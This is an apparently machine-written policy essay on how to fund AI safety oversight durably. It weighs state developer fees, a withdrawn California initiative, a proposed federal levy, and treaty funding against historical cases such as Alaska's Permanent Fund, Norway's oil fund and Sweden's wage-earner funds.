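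New York created an office to enforce its AI safety law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the office's operating costs, but gives no total. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will charge a similar fee from the same month. The Senate-passed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly also lets the state recover any shortfall from earlier years, but sends penalties to a general fund of the attorney general.

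These fees protect taxpayers more than they protect the office. Suppose six developers split an office's $6 million budget equally, each paying $1 million. If a governor who disliked the law cut the budget to $600,000, each developer's fee would fall to $100,000. The developers would gain from the cut, whereas drug companies lose when the FDA shrinks.

Illinois comes closest to requiring safety spending. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The law sets no minimum audit budget, and the audits check compliance with the law rather than fund new research. The requirement could still last, because auditing firms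 that build a business on it will want to keep it.

Developers also have to follow their own published plans. A company whose plan promised $100 million for safety research could therefore face a penalty for not spending it. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far less than the company would save. The company could also change its plan, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These laws make it harder for companies to abandon promises quietly, but give them little reason to make expensive commitments.

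CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with failed proposals and finds that states passed the versions closest to what companies were already doing. New York and California both dropped mandatory outside evaluation before their laws were final.

The laws also face opposition from the Trump administration, which plans to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI rules. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge such rules in court. A state that charged developers hundreds of millions of dollars would be an obvious target.

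### The California ballot initiative

A California proposal that would have raised more money than any of these laws never reached the voters. Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident with no political campaign experience, filed it in December 2025. It would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission with power to fine developers and delay the expansion of their models.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would have set up a fund that the state could use only to administer the act. Companies would have paid between $250,000 and $5 million to register, and the commission could then have charged each up to 0.5% of its California revenue a year, with a maximum of $20 million. A company would have reached that maximum at $4 billion of California revenue, so one with $20 billion would have paid an annual charge of at most 0.1%.

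The proposal set no minimum level of funding. The commission could have set a rate well below 0.5%, and five companies paying the maximum would have contributed $100 million a year in total. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) estimated that the actual cost would be in the tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by the fees and penalties.

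Oldham also barred the commission from imposing obligations on a company except to deal with harms its own systems caused. This limit would have made the charges easier to defend in court but harder to use for research that benefits everyone. If a company paid in advance for job losses that did not happen within three years, the commission would have had to refund or credit the money.

The proposal was much better protected against later legislators. In California, the legislature cannot amend a law that voters passed unless the law allows it. Oldham's text allowed amendments by two-thirds of each house if they served the act's purposes, but required another public vote on any amendment that weakened enforcement or reduced the commission's powers. The commissioners would have served staggered six-year terms, and the governor would have appointed only three of the seven.

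A state initiative cannot bind Congress, however. The initiative's text said that only an express federal ban or a direct conflict with federal law could override it, but federal courts would have decided that question.

Getting on the ballot is difficult. Proponents needed 546,651 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Californian initiative campaigns cost nearly $8.5 million on average in 2024 (Ballotpedia News, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calculated that only 19% of the initiatives submitted since 1911 have gathered enough signatures.

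Oldham withdrew his proposal on 26 February 2026, three weeks after the state cleared it for signature gathering. He blamed pressure from OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). By then it had emerged that his stepbrother was a senior employee of Anthropic. Oldham said he had written the measures himself, with legal help from chatbots. A separate proposal would have created a board, also funded by fees, to oversee nonprofits that had turned into companies. It failed to gather enough signatures by August, according to the California Secretary of State.

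### A levy with a floor, in numbers

Congress could charge AI developers 0.3% of their AI sales to American customers, exempting each company's first $500 million. If sales above that threshold came to $100 billion a year, the levy would raise $300 million, compared with the roughly $10 million CAISI has been receiving. Anthropic, whose 2026 revenue has run at about $44 billion a year, would pay at most about $130 million even if all its customers were American.

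Fines would be a poor substitute for committed safety funding because they bring in money only when companies break the rules. A regulator that prevented violations would have no income from them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue and giving governments the power to block dangerous models. It left the funding of its separate proposals for workers to later debate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

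The levy would go into a trust fund, and the testing agency could spend it without an annual vote. Congress would also have to keep contributing at least $20 million a year of ordinary tax money, the amount in Representative Obernolte's bill. Otherwise Congress could cut its own contribution as soon as the levy revenue arrived, as it did with the Superfund.

Copying the FDA's floor exactly would be a mistake. If the levy stopped whenever Congress paid less than $20 million, developers could save $300 million by persuading Congress to pay $19 million. Drug companies defend the FDA's appropriation because they want what the fees buy, but AI developers can currently release a model without waiting for a government test, so many would be glad to see the levy end.

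The floor would work better if the levy rose whenever Congress funded less than the floor requires, for example by $2 for every $1 of shortfall.

| | Congress pays | Developers pay | Agency receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress meets the floor | $20 million | $300 million | $320 million |
| Congress halves its payment, and the levy stops | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Congress halves its payment, and the levy rises by twice the shortfall | $10 million | $320 million | $330 million |

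With the rising levy, developers would pay an extra $20 million if Congress cut its contribution by $10 million, so they would have reason to lobby against the cut. Congress might still make the companies pay, but the agency would not lose funding.

Another way to give developers a stake would be to require a test before a model's release. A developer that expected a model to earn $1 billion a month would lose about that much if a shortage of testers delayed it for a month, so it would want the agency to have enough staff. But it would also want quick approvals, which would put the agency under the same pressure as the FDA.

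Revenue may swing sharply, so the agency should not spend each year's receipts as they come in. If the levy raised $300 million for two years and then $150 million, a rule setting spending at the average of the last three years' receipts would give the agency $250 million in the third year. The fund would need at least $100 million in reserve to cover the difference.

A hostile director is harder to guard against. The law could require the agency to commit at least 80% of that average every year and send any shortfall to a fixed list of universities and independent testing institutes. If the average were $300 million, the agency would have to commit $240 million. If the director committed only $40 million, ten recipients on the list would get $20 million each. Unlike the CFPB's borrowers, each would know exactly what the government owed it and could afford to sue.

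Long contracts would delay the effects of a repeal. Suppose the agency signed $100 million of research contracts every year and paid each one in equal yearly installments over five years, starting in the year it signed. If Congress ended the levy after the fifth year, the government would still owe $200 million. The contracts would need to promise compensation for cancellation, because in 2025 the federal government ended thousands of research grants before their terms were up.

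None of this would stop a determined majority from repealing the levy and paying what it owed. The amounts also depend on the assumed sales, and a company such as Google, which builds AI into products it sells for other reasons, could underreport its AI sales. At $500,000 each, $300 million would pay for 600 testers, more than the agency could quickly find. It might be better to start the levy at a third of that rate and raise it on a schedule written into the law.

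### Agreements between governments

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked governments for both money and rules. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help poorer countries obtain skills, data and affordable compute. He said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. The fund would share the gains from AI more widely, but it would not test models for safety, and contributions would be voluntary.

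In November he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The request would bind governments only if they turned it into a treaty with payments, inspections or penalties.

Payments to voluntary international funds depend on who is in office. In 2014 the United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change. The Obama administration paid $1 billion, the Trump administration refused to pay the rest, and the Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023. In 2025 Trump cancelled the outstanding pledges.

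A treaty can set each country's share of safety funding. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If the same scale applied to a $300 million international testing body, the United States would owe $66 million a year and China about $60 million. Each could see whether the other had paid, which would reduce the fear of funding safety alone.

A government may not pay its share even when the commitment is binding. The United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving the World Health Organization, as its terms of membership required, and left in January 2026 still owing about $260 million in dues. No court could make it pay. A safety treaty might also be easier for the United States to leave than to join, because a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty but in practice can withdraw without it.

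Governments could keep the payments out of their own budgets by charging companies under the treaty. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills work this way. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country pay in proportion to the amount, so finance ministers have no contribution to cut. An AI fund could charge data centre owners according to capacity, which inspectors can measure more easily than a developer's AI revenue.

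The United States never joined those oil-spill funds and runs its own. If it also stayed out of an AI fund, members could collect fees on data centres in their territory and on sales to their residents, but not on most of the American computing capacity that trains the leading models.

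## What keeps a bargain in place

A safety levy might raise a few hundred million dollars a year. Some older bargains over much larger sums show why people keep or abandon them. Alaska and Norway have saved oil money for decades. Sweden created funds to give workers a stake in companies and abolished them eight years later. Yet a 1938 agreement between Swedish unions and employers shaped their relations for about three decades without setting any money aside.

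### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

In 1969 Alaska leased oil land around Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times the state's annual budget, and spent it all before any oil flowed. Goldsmith (2011), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, says the experience convinced most Alaskans that the state needed a savings account. In 1976 they voted two to one for a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund.

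Alaska may invest the Permanent Fund's principal but not spend it. To change that, two-thirds of each house of the legislature would have to propose an amendment and a majority of voters would have to approve it. The fund has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

The fund's income has weaker protection. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an equal yearly dividend. By law, officials add up the fund's income over five years, take 21% of the total and set aside half of that for dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividends would come to $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people.

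Governor Jay Hammond, who promoted the dividend, hoped to create a "militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist any raid on the fund, as Marks recounts in *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017). For years this seemed to work. In 1999 the governor at the time and most legislators backed a plan to trim the dividend and spend some of the fund's money on public services. About 82% of voters opposed it in an advisory ballot, according to Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*.

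Oil prices fell sharply from 2014. By 2017 Alaska had a budget of $4.3 billion and revenue of $1.2 billion. It had no personal income tax, because legislators had abolished it in 1980 when oil money was plentiful. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote but did not hold one.

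One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed automatic dividends. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The amendment reserves money going into the fund, but the legislature must approve any spending of the fund's income each year, and the governor can veto that spending.

Alaska's dividends have stayed low. The Cordova Times compared the formula with the actual payments for 2016 and 2017. For 2026, the formula figure comes from *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), a column by a campaigner for full dividends, and the payment figure comes from El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

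| Year | Dividend under the formula | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2026 | About $3,900 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

In Alaska's 2026 budget debate, the full Permanent Fund dividend would have cost roughly $2.5 billion, about two-thirds of the $3.8 billion that the fund sent to the state. A House committee approved $3,800 a person, on condition that three-quarters of legislators agreed to withdraw nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. Three Republicans then joined the majority coalition to remove the withdrawal, and the House settled on about $1,500 a person, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

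Alaska Senate leaders wanted a $1,000 dividend. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Bert Stedman, who co-chairs the Senate's finance committee, said schools were "literally falling apart" and the money should go to repairs.

Alaskans could see exactly how much they had lost, but many also use the schools and would pay any new tax. Poorer families lost a larger share of their income. A family of four received $4,800 instead of $15,600, a loss equal to more than a quarter of a $40,000 income but less than 3% of a $400,000 income.

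### Norway's limit on withdrawals

Norway's oil fund holds about €2.1 trillion, or roughly €370,000 per resident, and pays residents no dividends. The state puts all its net oil income into the fund and draws on it to balance the budget. Since 2001 the government has followed a guideline, accepted by parliament, that limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. The limit was 4% of the fund's value at first and has been 3% since 2017. The guideline is not in the constitution, and no court enforces it.

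*New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (The Nordic Page, 2016) noted that governments had rarely used more than 3% of the oil fund, even though the limit was then 4%. For 2027, ministers propose to use 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% (Solsvik and Wagner, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*, 2026). At 3%, they could take about 68 billion more. The budget has many competing uses for the money, including 85 billion kroner for Ukraine and 16.4 billion to help households with electricity prices (Report, *Норвегия планирует использовать почти $64 млрд из нефтефонда в рамках госбюджета-2027*, 2026).

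Norway's Labour government has no majority and must negotiate its budget with four other parties. That makes it harder for one party to abandon the limit, though all five could agree to spend more. Norway also kept its income tax and value-added tax when the oil money arrived, so it depends less on its fund than Alaska does on its own. And the fund is not allowed to invest in Norway, so local businesses have little reason to lobby its managers.

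Marks cites Norway as evidence that a fund can survive without a dividend. He estimates that if Alaska had kept and invested the $21 billion it paid out through 2016, its fund would have held $135 billion instead of $55 billion. Alaska's constitution already protected the principal, so the dividend may have been an expensive way to defend it. But Alaskans got to spend the $21 billion, and paying them was one of the programme's purposes.

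The growth of Norway's fund has also made its spending limit easier to keep. Ministers plan to spend 25 billion kroner more in 2027 than in 2026, at the same 2.7% of the fund. If the fund lost half its value, the planned 608.4 billion kroner would be 5.4% of it. The guideline lets governments adjust to such a loss over several years, but they would still have to raise taxes, cut spending or persuade parliament to relax the limit.

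### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions tried to gain ownership of companies. From the 1950s, LO, the main confederation of blue-collar unions, pursued similar pay rises at all firms, whatever their profits. This left the most profitable firms with money that their workers might otherwise have won. In 1975, LO's economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger firms issue new shares worth 10–20% of their profits to funds that the unions controlled (Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*).

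Under that plan the funds would eventually have owned most of the larger firms. Suppose a company earns a yearly profit of 10% of its market value and issues the fund new shares worth 20% of that profit. The fund would gain shares worth 2% of the company each year and own half of it after about 35 years. Meidner openly wanted to take power from private owners, and employers saw the plan as a threat to their existence.

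The Social Democrats, the party allied with LO, weakened the proposal several times. By 1981 they had replaced the compulsory share issues with share purchases on the market. The law they passed in 1983 created five regional funds, paid for by a payroll charge and a 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. Each fund could receive 400 million kronor a year until 1990 and hold at most 8% of the votes in a listed company. Workers did not get individual accounts, which white-collar unions had wanted.

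Employers campaigned against the funds throughout. Public opposition rose from 38% to 57% between September 1981 and August 1982, and at least 75,000 people marched against the funds in October 1983. The Social Democrats still won the elections of 1982 and 1985, when voters ranked other issues as more important. The funds lasted until a centre-right government took office in 1991.

By then the funds held assets worth 20.1 billion kronor and owned 2.6% of the Swedish stock market. In *Swedish wage-earner funds*, Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found that the funds had generally met their financial goals but had given workers little influence over companies. The compromises that made the funds politically possible had therefore removed much of the workers' reason to defend them.

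The new government gave the money to research foundations and venture-capital funds, partly so that the Social Democrats could not restore the wage-earner funds. The state auditor later said that selling the shares so quickly had lost 3 billion kronor. But the transfer worked as a commitment device, because when the Social Democrats returned to power in 1994, only about 370 million kronor remained in the fund that had liquidated the assets by 1996. They put that money into a new pension fund that invested in smaller firms.

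### The 1938 agreement

LO and SAF, the employers' confederation, signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden, near Stockholm, in December 1938. It set procedures for negotiations and disputes. The two sides organised themselves without much government intervention, according to nordics.info's *Sweden’s Saltsjöbaden Agreement*.

Each side had already shown it could hurt the other. Employers defeated a general strike in 1909, and the share of workers in unions did not return to its earlier peak until 1919. In 1925 employers locked out a large number of workers to force concessions, but the unions held out and kept their existing terms. Kjellberg (1990), in *The Swedish Trade Union System*, sees that year as the end of the employers' dominance.

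Suppose an employer earns 50 a year while it keeps a wage agreement with a union. If it cut wages, it could earn 65 for one year before the union responded, then 35 a year during a three-year dispute. It would gain 15 and lose 45, so it would keep the agreement. If AI could do much of the strikers' work, the dispute might reduce its earnings only to 48 a year. The employer would then gain 15 and lose 6, so it would break the agreement.

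Another threat came from the government, which intervened in a building dispute in the 1930s and considered further regulation that neither confederation wanted. In 1941 LO also changed its rules to centralise power, which made its promises on behalf of member unions more reliable. American unions could not easily make such a bargain over AI because, as Kjellberg notes, the AFL-CIO does not negotiate wage agreements.

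The arrangement weakened from the late 1960s. Union members wanted more say in management, employers refused, and LO turned to parliament. Laws followed in the 1970s, including one in 1976 that required employers to negotiate over major changes at work. Legislation had given the unions a better alternative, so they had less reason to rely on agreements with employers.

### Conditions for a lasting bargain

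The Swedish and oil-fund cases suggest several conditions that help a bargain last:

- The people who benefit notice a loss and can do something about it. Alaskans know the size of their dividend, while Swedish workers received no payment from the wage-earner funds that they could miss.
- The assets have already moved to an owner who will defend them. Sweden's research foundations were harder to reverse than the wage-earner funds, which were government agencies.
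- Several parties must agree to any change. One governor could halve Alaska's dividend, but spending the principal would take both houses and the voters.
- Outsiders can check the accounts easily. Anyone can compare Norway's 2.7% with its 3% limit, whereas two Swedish agencies disagreed over whether the wage-earner funds had trailed the stock market by 1.5% or 5%.
- Payments continue unless someone votes to stop them. Alaska's royalties flow into its fund automatically, but dividends need a new vote every year.

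*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an economic model to reach the similar conclusion that AI gains benefit the public broadly only if they are visible, lasting and open to a public claim.

None of the conditions was enough alone. Alaskans noticed the cuts to their dividend and still lost most of it, while Norway kept its limit without a legal lock. Both places are also rich, with working courts and small populations. Unlike their oil, AI profits can move abroad, so an American fund would need stronger protection to achieve the same result.

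### When a lock protects a bad bargain

Making a bargain hard to break also makes it hard to correct. The delegates who wrote Alaska's original constitution banned reserving taxes for particular purposes. They considered the practice a "fiscal evil" because it took control of spending away from elected politicians. On that view, legislators were doing their job when they chose schools over dividends in 2026.

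The risk is greater with AI because nobody knows which companies will earn the most. If a law locked in a public stake in model developers alone, and the profits went to data-centre owners, the public's stake would be in the wrong companies.

The usual way to keep a bargain in place is to schedule a review, perhaps every ten years. If the terms expired whenever a review ended without agreement, opponents could end the bargain by blocking renewal, as happened with the Superfund taxes.

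A review can also reopen the whole division of the gains, letting a majority rewrite it in its own favour. The law could prevent that by letting reviewers change only some terms, and only within limits. For example, reviewers could set the payout of a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year anywhere between 3% and 5%, but they could not cancel the public's ownership. Norway lowered its spending limit from 4% to 3% without abandoning its fund.

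Workers who expect to have much less bargaining power in ten years should want any review of who owns the shares to be narrow. They have less to fear from a wide review of technical matters, such as which safety tests the money pays for, because these details will become outdated quickly.

### When the government owns shares in companies it regulates

Public ownership can make safety rules less popular. Suppose the public owned a 50% stake in the companies covered by the Sanders bill, which his office valued at $7 trillion, and a rule delaying new models cut share prices by 2%. The public's stake would lose $140 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each resident would receive about $20 less a year.

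The rule could still be worthwhile. If it prevented accidents with an expected cost of $400 billion, the public would gain $260 billion after its losses on the shares. But residents would notice their smaller payments more than the accidents the rule prevented. The visible accounts that help people defend a fund could therefore turn them against a safety rule. Treasury officials who rely on the income might oppose the rule even if voters didn't mind losing $20.

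Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared the American government's current shareholdings to a referee having "a personal stake in the teams", according to CBS News. Some Democrats worry that the government could favour companies it partly owns when it issues permits. The government has a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions. A similar veto at an AI company might stop an unsafe release, but officials could also use it to protect jobs or the share price.

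A public fund might also make the government less willing to promote competition if the treasury comes to depend on AI rents. In Nayebi's model, opening up a concentrated AI market can reduce the rents available to the public, even though it may make the market fairer and more resilient.

In the same model, the cost of safety rules need not be a large obstacle. The money available to the public depends on its share of the AI rents left after operating and compliance costs. If that share is a third and new safety costs consume a tenth of the rents, raising the share to about 37% would bring in the same money. However, the companies' other owners would then bear the whole cost, and they would resist.

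#### Separating the two roles

Giving the public non-voting shares would reduce the conflict. Officials could not direct a company through shareholder votes, though they would still lose money when its share price fell. But the public would also give up the votes that Sanders wants to use to block dangerous decisions. Sweden's experience suggests that limiting voting power does not satisfy opponents of public ownership. Employers there kept campaigning against the funds despite the 8% limit.

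The fund could also spread its money widely. If AI companies' shares fall by 20%, a fund with half its money in them loses 10%, while a fund with a tenth in them loses 2%. But a fund that sold nearly all of its AI shares would provide less insurance for workers whom AI replaces. A fund holding every listed company in proportion to its size would keep some of that insurance.

A separate regulator would address the conflict more directly. Its leaders should not manage the fund, and its budget should not depend on the fund's yearly profit. This kind of separation helped in Alaska, where the fund's managers have no role in setting oil taxes, so the fund was not involved when legislators took bribes over those taxes. But a president who can dismiss the regulator's leaders could still press them to protect the share price.

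### A public fund with a fixed share for safety

A law could combine these protections. Suppose AI companies gave an independent trust $1 trillion in non-voting shares, about 7% of the combined value of the companies in the Sanders bill, by his office's estimate. The trust would gradually exchange most of those shares for shares in the wider market.

Every resident would own the same number of units in the trust but could not sell them. A separate safety endowment, with its own board, would own 2% of the units and spend its income on testing and research. Each year the trust would pay out 4% of its average value over the past five years, without needing a vote in Congress. If that average were $1 trillion, the trust would pay out $40 billion, or about $112 to each resident and $800 million to the endowment. The endowment's payment would be roughly 80 times CAISI's recent budget.

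#### A new majority

A hostile Congress could stop companies from contributing more shares, but taking back existing units would be harder because the Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property. Residents would still have to convince a court that their units were property. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, partly because Congress had reserved the power to change the programme. The law creating the trust would need to give up that power explicitly, and a court might still side with Congress.

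A popular Congress might endanger the trust more than a hostile one. It could offer to sell all the trust's assets and pay each resident about $2,800, equal to 25 years of dividends. Many people would accept, and future residents would have no vote. The Alaskan legislators who wanted larger dividends in 2026 were also the ones prepared to draw down the state's savings, and the three-quarters vote requirement made that harder. Congress could require a similar majority for a sale, but a later Congress could repeal the requirement.

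The endowment might survive better because it would be a separate legal owner, like Sweden's research foundations. Dividing its $20 billion among all residents would give each only $57, so few voters would have a strong personal reason to raid it or defend it. It would therefore need allies, such as universities and testing firms that relied on its grants.

#### A fall in share prices

Suppose the trust's value halves after four steady years, before it has sold many AI shares. The five-year average falls only from $1 trillion to $900 billion, so the yearly payment falls from $40 billion to $36 billion. If prices did not recover, the payment would keep falling until it reached $20 billion in the fifth year, and withdrawals would lower it further.

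The safety endowment should not have to lay off researchers after a crash, especially if an AI accident caused it. The trust could keep the endowment's payment at $800 million by taking $80 million from the dividends in the first year. This would cost each resident 23 cents that year and $1.14 by the fifth year, still small beside dividends that had fallen to about $55.

With the averaging, a trust worth $500 billion that paid out $36 billion would be spending 7.2% of its value and selling shares while prices were low. Limiting payments to 5% of current value would protect the principal and leave a larger fund for later residents, but dividends would immediately drop from $112 to about $69.

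#### A weakened labour movement

Workers would keep their units even if they could no longer strike effectively. This is the design's main advantage over an agreement like Saltsjöbaden, which relied on each side being able to hurt the other. But a dividend of $112 a year would replace very little pay. If labour's share of a $30 trillion economy fell by one percentage point, workers would lose about $300 billion a year, more than seven times the trust's total dividends. At a 4% payout, the trust would need $7.5 trillion to replace that sum.

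An automatic trigger could make the fund grow as workers lose income. For each point that labour's share of income fell, companies might have to issue another 5% of their shares to the trust. At today's valuation, that would add $700 billion to the fund and $28 billion to its yearly payments, less than a tenth of the income workers had lost. The shares would probably be worth more if owners received a larger part of the income, but nobody knows how much more. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and companies would argue over the cause.

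The trigger would take effect just when the companies had the most money to fight it and the unions had the least power to defend it. Its defence would then depend mainly on voters who received dividends, including people who had never belonged to a union.

Some companies might also support the arrangement if it bound their competitors. After Swedish employers defeated the unions in 1909, textile firms still offered a national wage agreement to a union that had almost disappeared. Swedish employers generally wanted such agreements partly to stop rivals from paying less. An AI company that had already given up 7% of its shares could want every new competitor to do the same, but that would give it no reason to support giving up another 5%.
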